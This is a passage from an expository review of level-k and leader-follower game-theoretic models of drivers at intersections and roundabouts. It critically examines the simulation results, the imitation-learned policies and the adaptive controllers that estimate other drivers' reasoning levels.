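The model describes each car by its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. In one step of Δt = 0.25 seconds these change as follows:

- x becomes x + v cos(θ) Δt
- y becomes y + v sin(θ) Δt
- v becomes v + a Δt
- θ becomes θ + ω Δt

The driver chooses the acceleration a and the turning rate ω together, as one of six actions. In the 2018 roundabout study, Tian and colleagues list these as holding speed and heading, accelerating at 2.5 m/s², braking at 2.5 m/s², braking hard at 5 m/s², and turning left or right at 45 degrees a second. The car therefore cannot steer and brake in the same quarter of a second, though it can alternate between them.

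Drivers use receding-horizon planning. At every step a driver looks four steps ahead, or one second, and chooses the sequence of actions that maximises

R₁ + 0.8 R₂ + 0.64 R₃ + 0.512 R₄,

where R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With six actions at each of four steps there are 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences to compare.

The reward for each step is the sum of six terms. Its calculation uses two rectangles around each car: a collision zone of 5 by 2 metres, slightly larger than the car itself, and a separation zone of 8 by 2.4 metres.

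| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision zone overlaps another car's | −1 if so, otherwise 0 | 1,000 |
| Collision zone crosses the edge of the road | −1 if so, otherwise 0 | 500 |
| Separation zone overlaps another car's | −1 if so, otherwise 0 | 100 |
| Car crosses into oncoming traffic's side or leaves by the wrong lane | −1 if so, otherwise 0 | 50 |
| Distance to a point in the target lane | minus the distance in metres | 5 |
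| Speed | metres per second | 1 |

The weights make a car brake even for a predicted near miss, if braking avoids it. For a car heading straight for its target at 5 m/s, the highest speed the model allows, holding that speed over one plan earns about 17 points more than braking hard to a halt. A single step in which two separation zones overlap subtracts between 51 and 100 points, depending on how soon it comes, and a collision subtracts at least 512.

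All levels share this reward function, so the "aggressive" level-2 driver is just as averse to collisions as the "conservative" level-1 driver. It goes ahead only because it predicts that the other car will stop. Real drivers may push in for other reasons, such as being in a hurry or enjoying it. The levels alone do not represent a hurried driver, but an engineer could do so by raising the weights on speed and distance.

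The one-second plan is just long enough for an emergency stop. Hard braking from 5 m/s takes four steps and a little over 3 metres. Gentle braking from the same speed takes two seconds, so a driver cannot foresee the end of a gentle stop and does not respond to a conflict two seconds away. Tian and colleagues defend the low top speed, 18 km/h, by citing Californian advice to stay under 15 miles an hour (24 km/h) when crossing an uncontrolled highway intersection. The short plan also needs a low top speed, because at 10 m/s a car would need two seconds of hard braking and could run out of room before its plan showed any danger.

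### The same number, the opposite driver

The level-0 driver here avoids the positions other cars occupy at the moment of planning, but wrongly assumes that the cars will stay there. If a car is approaching from the side and has not yet reached the crossing, the level-0 driver treats the road as clear and drives on.

The highway simulator starts from the opposite assumption about instinctive driving, and this reverses the drivers at the levels above.

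| | Highway simulator | Intersection model |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | brakes behind slower cars, never changes lanes | proceeds as if all others were parked |
| Level 1 | speeds up and overtakes, expecting others to keep to their lanes | gives way, expecting others to push through |
| Level 2 | holds back beside a car that might change lanes | proceeds, expecting others to give way |

A level-1 driver is thus bold on the highway and careful at the intersection. If most people are level-1 thinkers, the highway model predicts that most drivers overtake, and the intersection model predicts that most hesitate. Both predictions can be true, since people may drive differently in the two places. The laboratory experiments support neither, because researchers counted steps of thinking from a starting point that nobody has measured for driving.

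*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) calls the choice of level 0 critical because the behaviour of every driver in the hierarchy depends on it. The rules it lists include the obstacle avoidance of Tian and colleagues and "maxmax", under which a driver picks the action whose best possible outcome is highest. In the Go/Yield example, a maxmax driver goes because the best result is 1 for going and 0 for yielding. Both rules produce an aggressive level 0 in this example, though they could lead to different actions on a road blocked by a stationary car.

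Level 0 mostly describes what level-1 players assume about other people, so each level-0 rule is a guess about the stereotype drivers have of other drivers. Drivers on a motorway may well assume that the cars around them will carry on as they are, and drivers at a junction may well fear that someone will suddenly pull out in front of them. These guesses are plausible, but they can be tested only by finding out what drivers expect, separately from what they do.

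Neither the levels nor the reward function includes a right-of-way rule. In the model, a car on the main road of a T-junction has no priority over one joining from the side, and a car already on a roundabout has no priority over one about to enter. Li's dissertation later used level-k reasoning for highways, where driving style matters most, and leader-follower roles for intersections, where traffic rules and etiquette matter most. Tian and colleagues point out that level-k reasoning has the advantage of producing drivers who differ from one another, whereas all the cars in their earlier leader-follower model used the same strategy.

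### Teaching a neural network to copy the search

The highway drivers learned by trial and error over 177,147 possible observations. At an intersection, the driver observes the exact position, speed and heading of every car, and Tian and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning would need too much computation. The driver instead searches through the 1,296 sequences, but a level-2 driver has to search more than once. With three cars at the junction, it needs a level-0 plan for each of the three, then a level-1 plan for each of the other two, and finally its own level-2 plan. One car therefore needs six searches, covering 7,776 sequences, for each decision, and it makes four decisions a second.

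This is still far less work than searching through all the cars' moves together, which for three cars would mean 1,296³, or about 2.2 billion, combinations. Level-k reasoning avoids this because each search varies only one car's actions and takes the others' as given. Girard's slides from March 2019 also show a version in which each car considers only its two nearest neighbours. Even so, repeating these searches for dozens of cars over thousands of simulated journeys would be too slow for a test environment.

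Tian and colleagues therefore ran the search before the simulations and trained a neural network to copy its decisions. The network takes the state of the driver's own car, the states of the other cars and the level k, and returns an action. Each decision during a simulation then requires only one evaluation of the network.

The simplest way to train such a copy is to collect many traffic situations, label each with the action that the search chose, and fit the network to the labels. The 2018 roundabout study used this method, called supervised learning. Its weakness is that errors build up. A slightly wrong turn puts the car in a position that the training examples did not cover, where the network is more likely to make another mistake and move the car even further from those examples.

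A method called dataset aggregation, or DAgger, addresses this by adding the situations into which the network's own mistakes lead:

1. Train a first network on situations labelled by the search.
2. Let the network drive in simulation and record the situations it reaches.
3. Run the search on those situations to find what a true level-k driver would have done there.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, retrain the network on all of them, and repeat from step 2.

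The network thus learns to recover after drifting off course. In one case shown by Tian and colleagues, a car with a conventionally trained network entered a roundabout and failed to turn right sharply enough to get round the central island, whereas one with a DAgger-trained network made the turn.

The final network chose the same action as the search in 98.3% of the training examples and 97.8% of a further set of test examples. At four decisions a second, a 97.8% match would mean one different action about every 11 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. Many of these differences are probably harmless, such as braking a quarter of a second late on an empty road, but a few could be serious, and the match rate does not distinguish between them. The conventionally trained network that chose the automated car's actions in the roundabout study had scored almost as well, at 97.4%. The successful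 turn round the island is therefore more informative than the match rate, though it is only one example. Some of the failures in the tests that follow may come from copying errors rather than from level-k reasoning itself.

Another way to address the problem is to search faster. In 2026 Lin, Wu and colleagues combined a reasoning hierarchy with a tree search that discards unsafe actions before evaluating them. They also limited which cars the model treats as interacting, so computation grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of cars. They report collision-free coordination in real time at symmetric intersections.

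### What happens when the drivers meet

Tian and colleagues put only level-1 and level-2 drivers in their traffic because people in experiments are most often at those levels. They first set up scenes with three cars at each kind of junction, choosing starting positions that would show the failures clearly. Three level-2 cars collided at the four-way crossing, the T-junction and the roundabout. Three level-1 cars deadlocked at the T-junction, each waiting for the others. One level-2 car among two level-1 cars got through without trouble because it went first and they yielded.

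They then ran 2,000 episodes with random starting conditions for each combination of junction, number of cars and levels. An episode counted as a success if the ego vehicle, the car being scored, neither collided nor ended up in a deadlock. The other cars were all level 1, all level 2, or a mix in which each car was equally likely to be either. With 2,000 episodes, the sampling error in any one success rate is at most about 1.1 percentage points.

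Level-2 cars among other level-2 cars had the lowest success rates of all the pairings. Each driver wrongly assumes that the others are level-1, and continues to do so even when their behaviour contradicts this. Suppose two such drivers approach a crossing. A quarter of a second later, each sees that the other has not slowed down, but is still just as sure that the other will brake now. The prediction changes only when the cars are so close that even a level-1 driver could not avoid an overlap, and by then braking may be too late for both.

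Two level-1 cars are also wrong about each other, but their mistake only delays them, and they can try again. This explains why the aggressive pairing produces the worst results, even though the two kinds of false belief look symmetrical in the Go/Yield example. The success rate counts a collision and a deadlock as equal failures, so a driver that often blocks the junction could have the same score as one that often crashes.

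The success rate fell in every case as the number of cars grew. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the traffic. In the mixed traffic, each additional car also makes a level-2 driver more likely to be wrong about somebody, because level-2 drivers believe that everyone else is at level 1. This belief is true half the time with one other car, a quarter of the time with two, and only one time in sixteen with four.

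Roundabouts had the highest success rates of the three junction types. Tian and colleagues think this illustrates how roundabouts reduce conflicts between vehicles. Because everyone goes round in the same direction, cars merge instead of crossing one another's paths head-on or at right angles. No car in the simulation follows a rule to give way to traffic on the roundabout, and all cars have the same top speed at every junction, so the advantage cannot come from priority rules or a lower speed limit. The result is weaker evidence about level-k reasoning, because almost any model of drivers who sometimes misjudge each other would favour the layout with fewer crossing paths.

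### Are the collisions a fault?

Collisions are common in this model. Tian and colleagues argue that the high failure rate when level-2 drivers meet each other would be undesirable on real roads but is useful in a test environment. An automated car will sometimes meet a driver who expects it to give way, and its designers need to know how it will respond. A level-2 driver is aggressive but rational, because it pursues sensible aims under a mistaken belief. They argue that such a driver can be a more realistic opponent than one who acts at random or one from a worst-case model, who need not behave rationally.

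This is a good argument for including such drivers in a collection of test scenes. A controller has to handle aggressive drivers before it is ready for traffic, and staged conflicts reveal its weaknesses much sooner than ordinary driving would. It is a weaker argument for trusting the collision rates measured in the tests. In the mixed traffic, Tian and colleagues gave the two levels equal chances, so any two of the surrounding cars are both aggressive a quarter of the time. The share of aggressive drivers at real junctions could be much lower, and the measured collision rate would then be too high.

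The defence also assumes that the aggressive drivers make realistic mistakes. A person who expects the other car to stop will often brake on seeing that it isn't stopping. A fixed-level driver cannot revise its expectation, so it may cause some collisions that no attentive human would. A designer who tunes an automated car to avoid those collisions could make the car needlessly cautious.

### Two scenes and 56 recordings

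Tian and colleagues made two checks on realism. The first was whether a real car could follow the planned paths, since a car in the model moves like a point that can change its heading directly, without tyres or suspension. They simulated a car in more detail, including the forces on its tyres, and gave it a separate controller to track the planned motion between decisions. In the two examples they show, at a T-junction and a roundabout, the detailed car stayed close to the planned path and speed. This supports the claim that the plans are physically possible at up to 18 km/h, but it doesn't show whether people would choose them.

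For the second check they used INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic. They took two scenes from a T-junction, one with two cars and one with three, placed level-k cars in the same starting positions and ran the simulation. In both scenes, one car was level-2 and the rest were level-1. Tian and colleagues report that events unfolded as they had in the recordings.

Two successful reconstructions show that the model can produce realistic encounters, but not how often it does. Being able to choose the drivers' levels also makes the scenes easier to match. With two possible levels for each car, there are four ways to assign them in the first scene and eight in the second. If one car in a recording went first and the others waited, making that car level 2 and the rest level 1 will usually reproduce the order. A harder test would set each driver's level from the first second or so of a recording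 and then predict what the driver did next, over many scenes, including those where the prediction could be wrong.

Tian and colleagues also compared average speeds through T-junctions in 56 recorded scenarios and 2,000 simulated episodes, for different numbers of interacting cars. The simulated cars were slower on average, partly because some real drivers exceeded the model's top speed and partly because the road layouts differed. But speed varied with the number of cars in a similar way in both, and the 95% confidence intervals for the simulated average speeds lay inside those for the recorded ones.

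That last result is weaker than it sounds. With only 56 scenarios divided among several numbers of cars, the intervals for the recordings are wide, so the model could miss the true average by a fair margin and still fall inside them. Average speed is also weak evidence of how drivers reason, because cars that slowed down whenever another car was near might show the same trend. Tian and colleagues did not compare such a simple rule, or any other driver model, with the recordings.

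## An automated car that estimates the other drivers' levels

Drivers with fixed levels never correct their mistaken beliefs about each other. The Michigan and Bilkent group addressed this with an automated car that tracks another car's moves, estimates which level best predicts them, and plans its own moves on the assumption that the other driver reasons at that level.

At an intersection, an automated car can go first if it recognises the other driver as a cautious level-1 driver, and wait if it recognises an aggressive level-2 driver. In both cases the other driver expects that choice, so when the estimate is correct, each correctly predicts what the other will do, even though only the automated car has learned anything.

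### From a move to an estimate

In their 2019 study, Tian and colleagues gave the automated car two possible models of every other driver, level 1 and level 2, with a probability for each model. The controller repeats four steps every quarter of a second.

1. It works out what the other car would have done at level 1 and at level 2.
2. It compares both predictions with what the car did. If the car's acceleration and turning rate were a and ω, and a model predicted a′ and ω′, that model's error is √[(a − a′)² + (ω − ω′)²].
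3. It raises the probability P of the level with the smaller error to (1 − β)P + β, where β is a step size between 0 and 1. It leaves the other probability alone, then divides both by their sum so that they add up to one.
4. It plans the next second as a level-k driver would, but takes the other car to be at whichever level is now more probable.

Tian and colleagues set β to 0.6. Suppose levels 1 and 2 each start with a probability of 0.5, and the other car accelerates towards the crossing at 2.5 m/s². The level-1 model predicts gentle braking (−2.5 m/s²), an error of 5 m/s², and the level-2 model predicts a steady speed, an error of 2.5 m/s². Level 2 is closer, so its probability rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, while level 1 stays at 0.5. Dividing both by their sum, 1.3, gives about 0.62 for level 2 and 0.38 for level 1. If level 2 is also closer on the next move, its probability rises to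 0.69, and after a third such move it reaches 0.74.

Both levels often predict the same action, for instance when the cars are still far apart. Observing that action cannot show which level the other driver is using, so the controller keeps its previous probabilities.

Confidence grows slowly under this formula. Starting from even odds, n matching moves leave a doubt of 1/(2 + 0.6n), which is 12.5% after ten moves and still 5% after thirty. The controller's choice of level can nevertheless change quickly, because two informative moves in a row that fit the other level are enough to make that level the more probable one, no matter how long the history is.

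The controller acts on the more probable level as if it were certain, so a probability of 0.62 has the same effect as one of 0.99. In the Go/Yield example, a driver should go only if the chance that the other car will also go is below 1 in 51. Reaching that confidence under this update rule would take 82 matching moves, or more than 20 seconds, yet the controller may go after a single matching move. Its main protection is that it plans again a quarter of a second later and can still brake.

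Tian and colleagues first tested the adaptive car in three-car scenes like those in which fixed-level drivers had collided or deadlocked. At each of the three junction types, it met two level-1 cars, two level-2 cars, or one of each. It identified the other cars' levels and got through the junction in all nine scenes.

### Four junctions in Los Angeles

The larger test used a model of a Los Angeles neighbourhood with 560 metres of road, one four-way crossing, one roundabout and two T-junctions. A single automated car drove among cars that were all level 1, all level 2, or a random mix in which each car was equally likely to be either. Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes for each setting. The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the automated car hit another car or the edge of the road. The deadlock rate is the share in which it avoided a collision but had not finished its route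 after 300 seconds. This limit is generous because a car at the model's top speed could cover the whole network in under two minutes.

The adaptive controller was compared with a simpler, rule-based one, which keeps the car on a fixed path and controls only its speed. The rule-based controller treats another car as a conflict if the two cars' expected paths cross and the cars are closer than a set yielding distance, at first 14 metres. If there is a conflict, it picks whichever of four accelerations will leave its car farthest from the nearest conflicting car a quarter of a second later, assuming that the others hold their course and speed. If there is no conflict, it accelerates.

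With the adaptive controller, collisions and deadlocks both became more common as traffic grew, though collisions rose more slowly beyond 20 other cars, or one for every 28 metres of road. Both rates were lowest among level-1 cars and highest among level-2 cars, but the type of traffic mattered less than it had for drivers with fixed levels. Tian and colleagues estimate the success rate at a single junction as

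1 − (collision rate + deadlock rate)/4,

since the network has four junctions. By this measure, the adaptive car did about as well as the best fixed-level pairings, a level-1 car among level-2 cars and a level-2 car among level-1 cars. Drivers in those pairings start with expectations that fit the traffic, so the adaptive car lost little by having to discover the levels for itself.

As traffic got denser, the rule-based car's collision rate rose and then fell, while its deadlock rate kept rising. In dense traffic it was constantly giving way, so it hardly moved and hit fewer cars.

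The adaptive controller performed better overall, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. Its two candidate models were the same policies that drove the surrounding cars, and it shared their reward function, six actions and one-second plan. The rule-based controller used a yielding distance that later turned out to be too long. Tian and colleagues tuned that distance afterwards but did not repeat the comparison, so it is unknown how much of the adaptive controller's advantage would remain against a well-tuned rule-based controller.

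For the tuning, they put 15 other cars on the network and ran 2,000 episodes at each distance. They scored the episodes in penalty points, so a lower average was better. A collision counted for 10 points, a deadlock for 5, and a completed journey for 1/(v + 0.1), where v is the average speed in metres per second. A journey at 2 m/s counted for about 0.48 points and one at 4 m/s for about 0.24.

| Yielding distance | Performance |
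|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | good among level-1 cars, many collisions in the other traffic |
| 7.5 to 11 m | worst in all three kinds of traffic |
| 11.5 to 13 m | good in all three |
| above 13 m | many deadlocks |

The controller measures distance between the cars' centres, and each car's collision zone is 5 metres long, so a car with a 6-metre setting barely gives way. This works among level-1 drivers because they give way instead. With a setting in the middle range, the car neither goes first nor waits reliably, and it collides with both cautious and aggressive drivers. An engineer who chose a setting halfway between a bold one and a careful one could therefore get the worst results. The exact scores depend on counting one collision as two deadlocks, but another advantage of the range from 11.5 to 13 metres is that an engineer can choose it without knowing which kind of driver is more common.

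### Two ways to fail

Tian and colleagues show one failure for each controller. In the first, the adaptive car reaches a roundabout at the same time as a level-1 car on its left, and each gives way to the other. The adaptive car eventually goes, but too late to finish within 300 seconds. Tian and colleagues suggest that it needs to identify the other driver's level faster, perhaps with a larger step size.

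The update rule gives reason to doubt that remedy. With a step size of 0.6, two informative moves in a row are always enough to change the estimate, and the largest possible step size, 1, would only reduce that to one. That difference is small when the 300-second limit allows 1,200 decisions. The more likely problem is that informative moves were scarce. If both models predict that a waiting car will stay where it is, watching it wait doesn't change the estimate, whatever the step size. An error in the neural network that copies the controller's decisions could also have contributed.

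In the other failure, the rule-based car stops inside the roundabout because a car on its right has come within the yielding distance. The gap is still wide, so a level-2 car on its left expects the rule-based car to keep going, does not slow down, and hits it. A longer yielding distance can thus make a car less safe, because other drivers also have to predict what it will do. The rule can't account for this because it is based on the assumption that every other car will keep going whatever the rule-based car does.

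### Seven people at a keyboard

Real people had already tested an earlier version of the adaptive controller in Tian and colleagues' 2018 roundabout study. It faced one other car at a time and updated its estimate with a simpler formula that needed no final division. If the other car's last informative move fitted an aggressive driver, the probability P that the driver was aggressive became 0.4P + 0.6. If the move fitted a conservative driver, P became 0.4P. One aggressive move therefore raises P from 0.5 to 0.8.

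With these numbers, the probability is always at least 0.6 after an aggressive move and at most 0.4 after a conservative one. The controller switches at 0.5, so its choice depends only on the latest informative move. It therefore adapts quickly, but a single uncharacteristic move can mislead it.

In 1,000 simulated encounters with conservative and aggressive model drivers, the controller succeeded 93.4% of the time. Success meant that both cars reached their lanes without colliding, leaving the road, crossing onto the wrong side of the road or getting stuck. The other driver always exactly matched one of the two types the controller knew, so unfamiliar drivers did not cause the failures in the remaining 6.6% of encounters. Possible causes include late identification of the other driver's type, copying errors and the one-second plan.

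Seven people then drove the other car with a keyboard, ten times each, without knowing how the controller worked. The controller succeeded in 62 of the 70 runs, or 88.6%. One person accelerated towards the roundabout, noticed that the cars were getting too close, and slowed down. The automated car braked at first, then reclassified the driver as conservative and went ahead.

This result is encouraging because none of the seven participants was programmed to reason at any level. But with only 70 runs, the margin of error is at least 7 percentage points, so the test is too small to show whether people were harder to handle than the model drivers. Tian and colleagues note that the participants may have driven more aggressively than on a real road, since nobody could get hurt.

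### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Both update formulas give a narrow match as much weight as a decisive one. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, called such methods heuristic and replaced them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

new P(k) = P(move | k) P(k) / Σⱼ P(move | j) P(j).

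P(move | k) is the chance that a level-k driver would make the observed move. If the model drivers always chose the best action, a single unexpected move would permanently rule out a level. Li and colleagues therefore gave them quantal responses, which let them sometimes choose inferior actions.

Suppose a level-1 driver would accelerate with probability 0.1 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.8. If the automated car initially considers the two levels equally likely, seeing the other car accelerate raises the probability of level 2 from 0.5 to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the probabilities of accelerating had been 0.45 and 0.5, the probability of level 2 would have risen only to about 0.53, and if they had been equal, it would have stayed at 0.5. Bayes' rule therefore needs no special case for moves that are about equally likely at both levels.

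Li and colleagues also changed how the car uses the estimate, so that it plans against both levels, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the car a cognitive hierarchy player that learns the proportions from the driver it encounters. In the Go/Yield example, suppose the other driver has a 0.62 probability of being the type that yields and 0.38 of being the type that goes. A planner that acts only on the more probable type would go, but one that weighs both would wait, because going is worth about −38 and yielding about −0.6.

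The controller looks three one-second steps ahead and accepts only plans that, according to its current probabilities, have at least a 99% chance of keeping the cars a safe distance apart throughout. At a four-way crossing, that distance is 6 metres between centres. Li and colleagues tested the controller at the crossing, while overtaking and in a forced merge, each time against one level-1 and one level-2 driver. It crossed or merged ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver, and it took longer to return to its lane after overtaking the level-2 driver. These six runs show that the method can work, but not how often it fails, and the simulated lane changes were instantaneous.

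The same updating rule is still in use. The planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to changes in the other car's velocity to infer a hidden characteristic of its driver.

### Drivers who fit none of the models

In most of these tests, the simulated drivers came from the same family of models that the controller assumed, so the tests measure how well it picks the right model from a list that contains it. A real driver may not match any model on the list, and neither update method would detect this. The 2019 rule gives the full step to the model with the closer prediction, even if both predictions are poor. Bayes' rule also only compares the models with each other. If the probabilities of the observed move in the example had been 0.001 and 0.008, the probability of level 2 would again have risen to 0.89, although the move was very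 unlikely under both models.

Estimates can be wrong even when the car's list of possible levels is complete. In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) tested a lane-changing planner against level-1 and level-2 drivers who sometimes made mistakes. The planner gave the true level a probability above one half in about 80 to 87% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing between the two levels. It did best when it received a small extra reward for actions that reduced its uncertainty. For example, it could move half a metre towards the next lane and watch how the car there responded.

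They then tested the planner among cars that used a standard car-following formula instead of level-k reasoning. In half of the runs, these cars also gave way when the automated car came close. The table compares the planner, which is rewarded for reducing uncertainty, with a cautious planner that predicts other cars' paths with a neural network and uses no game theory. Each entry comes from 50 runs.

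| Other cars | Planner | Time to merge | Collisions | Failed to merge in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level-estimating | 5.5 s | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | Cautious | 20.1 s | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Level-estimating | 7.5 s | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | Cautious | 24.7 s | 2% | 0% |
| 6 | Level-estimating | 10.2 s | 8% | 6% |
| 6 | Cautious | 31.5 s | 4% | 16% |

The level-estimating planner was still useful with drivers outside its family of models. It merged about three times as fast as the cautious planner and had fewer failed merges in the densest traffic. It also crashed seven times in 150 runs, while the cautious planner crashed three times. There were too few crashes to tell which planner is safer, but the results do not support the idea that estimating levels prevents accidents.

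A distracted driver is a harder case, because such a driver does not respond to the automated car at all. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, simulated one at a roundabout. Their automated car estimated whether the other driver was a leader or a follower instead of estimating a level, but it used its list of driver models in the same way. When it relied fully on those models, it collided in 5 of 20 encounters. When it also estimated how well the models fitted, and took worst-case precautions if they fitted badly, it had no collisions.

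Real people may also change their level over time. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) had 30 volunteers play a guessing game against a computer program. In each of 150 rounds, the program hid a treasure on the left or right and the person chose where to dig. The program used Bayes' rule to estimate each player's level and how that level tended to change after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. It did only slightly better against simulated players who fitted its assumptions exactly, which suggests that the model captures part of how people play.

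Whether it captured levels of reasoning is less clear. In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger built a machine that won 5,218 of 9,795 plays of a similar game by looking for patterns in people's earlier choices, without any theory of levels. An estimator in a car also has much less data than one that plays 150 rounds against the same opponent, because an encounter at a junction lasts a few seconds. In the crossing, overtaking and merging tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the driver's level stayed constant throughout.

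An automated car can correctly predict what a driver will do next and still be wrong about why. A driver who pushes in may expect others to yield, or may just be in a hurry. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) therefore estimated drivers' levels and reward functions together from recorded traffic. They report that this explained the recorded driving better than assigning leader and follower roles in advance. But different combinations of beliefs and aims can produce the same movements. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) describes a method for inferring what each driver believes about the other. In a simulated lane change where two cars blocked each other, the method inferred that each driver initially believed the other was heading for the middle of the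 road. That belief would explain the deadlock, but the simulated drivers did not hold it.

An automated car may also meet another automated car that is estimating levels and so has no fixed level to discover. Tian and colleagues' 2019 tests each included only one adaptive car. When the levels are equally likely, their controller treats the other driver as level 2, so two such cars would both begin by giving way. Each could then take the other for a level-1 driver and go.

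The equal shares of level-1 and level-2 drivers in the mixed traffic are also an assumption. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of such models, still describes calibrating the shares from recordings of everyday driving as a possible way to make simulated traffic more realistic.

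## Leader-follower roles tested against level-k at the same intersections

Drivers at a junction often don't need to guess how deeply another driver reasons, because traffic rules settle who goes first. The level-k cars described so far follow no such rules. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) built a model around such rules in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*. In every pair of cars, the leader expects to go first and the follower expects to give way. They also put these cars at a crossing with cars that estimate levels.

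### Who leads

For each pair of cars, the model works down a list and stops at the first rule that gives an answer:

1. If both cars are inside the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. If at least one is still outside, the one closer to its entrance leads. A car already inside counts as closer than any car outside.
3. If the distances are about equal and the cars come from neighbouring roads, the one on the right leads.
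4. If there is still no leader, a car going straight leads a car that is turning.

Distances within half a metre of each other count as equal, because drivers can only judge them roughly. When no rule determines the leader, as when two cars facing each other are both going straight, both act as followers.

The list compares distances, not arrival times. A car 11 metres away at 2 m/s is therefore the leader over a car 12 metres away at 5 m/s, although the faster car would arrive about three seconds earlier. The model reassigns the roles every second, so the faster car would soon become the leader, but both cars would have started in the wrong roles.

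### Why the follower assumes the worst

In a standard leader-follower game, the follower sees the leader's move before replying. Drivers react with a delay, and in this model a driver who sees another car accelerate can respond only one second later. The follower therefore has to choose without knowing what the leader is doing at that moment. Li and colleagues have it pick the action a with the highest value of

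min R(a, b), taken over every action b open to the leader.

The leader knows that the follower reasons this way, so it can work out the follower's choice, f, and pick the action a that maximises R(a, f). In the Go/Yield example, the follower therefore yields, and the leader expects this and goes.

The leader has less influence here than in the standard game because the follower's choice depends on the cars' positions and speeds, but not on the move the leader is now considering. The leader therefore best-responds to a fixed action, as a level-1 driver does. The model resembles a level-k hierarchy that stops at level 1, with a worst-case planner as level 0, except that the right of way determines which driver reasons in which way, and both drivers can work out who has which role.

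The roles also change the drivers' objectives. Like the earlier intersection model, this one penalises overlaps between the separation zones around two cars. A follower plans with zones that reach 14 metres ahead of each car's centre, and a leader with zones that reach 5 metres. A follower would therefore tend to hang back even if it could predict the leader perfectly. The simulations do not show how much of its caution comes from the leader-follower game rather than the larger zones.

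The rest of the planning is simpler than in the level-k intersection model. Each car follows a fixed path and chooses only its acceleration (−4, −2, 0 or 2 m/s²) for each of the next two seconds, which gives 16 plans to compare. The top speed is again 5 m/s.

### Many cars, taken in pairs

To keep the computation manageable with many cars, the model splits the traffic into pairs. For each of its plans, a car works out the reward it would get against every other car within 30 metres, as a leader against some and a follower against others. It keeps the lowest of these rewards as the plan's score, then chooses the plan with the highest score. Here is an example with invented numbers:

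| Plan | Against car A, which it leads | Against car B, which it follows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 7 | −120 | −120 |
| Brake | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The car brakes even though it has the right of way over car A. Only a car that leads all the others can use its right of way freely.

Splitting the traffic into pairs can make a leader's predictions wrong, because it assumes that each follower considers only the other car in their pair, when the follower may be braking for a third car. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because a driver who would give way in one pair is unlikely to go first once they also consider the other cars.

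The right-hand rule fails when four cars reach a four-way crossing together. Each car leads the one on its left and follows the one on its right, so no car leads all the others, and all four stop. Real drivers usually end such a deadlock when one of them edges forward, and the model imitates this. Once all the cars in conflict have stopped and none has chosen to move, each accelerates slightly with a probability of 25%, provided that it would not hit the others if they stayed still. A car that moves ahead alone is soon more than half a metre closer to the crossing than the others, so it leads them all and crosses first.

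With four cars, the chance that exactly one moves on a given attempt is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42%. Nobody moves 32% of the time, and two or more cars move 26% of the time. With eight cars, the chance that two or more move rises to 63%, so a single mover is not the most likely outcome of a first attempt. The method can still work, and Li and colleagues show a scene in which eight cars arrive at once, one edges forward, and the others then cross in clockwise order.

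### Up to ten cars

For a broader test, Li and colleagues generated random junctions with three, four or five roads and put 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 cars on them, with 100 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if every car reached its destination within 60 seconds and none collided.

All runs with two or four cars succeeded at the three-way and four-way junctions. The success rate at these junctions stayed above 90% with up to ten cars, but it fell to 84% at five-way junctions with ten cars. At four-way junctions with six cars, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost 50% in an older model that let cars choose only between stopping and going and did not account for how they were moving. Each combination was run 100 times, so these figures are approximate, and the true failure rate could be up to about 3% even where every run succeeded.

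Most of the collisions happened when two or more cars edged forward at the same moment to end a deadlock. Human drivers can also use eye contact and gestures, which the model leaves out.

These success rates are not comparable with those of the level-k traffic in the study by Tian and colleagues. That study scored only one car per episode, so a crash between two other cars did not count. Here, a single crash or late arrival makes the whole run a failure. The junctions, numbers of cars and time limits also differed.

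Li and colleagues checked their model against two scenes of real traffic, one with three cars and one with four, from video of a junction in Canmore, Alberta. They started simulated cars from the same positions and speeds, and the cars then moved much as they had in the video. But the junction had traffic lights, and the scenes included only cars that were legally allowed to enter. The lights had already prevented most conflicts between crossing roads, so the scenes are a weak test of the rules for deciding who leads.

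They also compared average journey times with an official rating scale for junctions. With two or four cars, the times fell in the 10 to 15 second band, which is the rating for light traffic. With six to ten cars, they fell in the 15 to 25 second band, which is the rating for busier traffic. However, the scale measures delay, while the simulated times cover the entire journey, including the time a car would need on an empty road. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model delays drivers by a realistic amount.

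The leader-follower model's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. The computation for each car grows in proportion to the number of nearby cars, because each one adds a pair. The adaptive level-k model in the same study considers every combination of levels the other cars might have. With three possible levels, two other cars give 9 combinations and nine give 19,683. Most of the reduction comes from splitting the traffic into pairs, though, which a level-k planner could also do.

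### Roles meet levels

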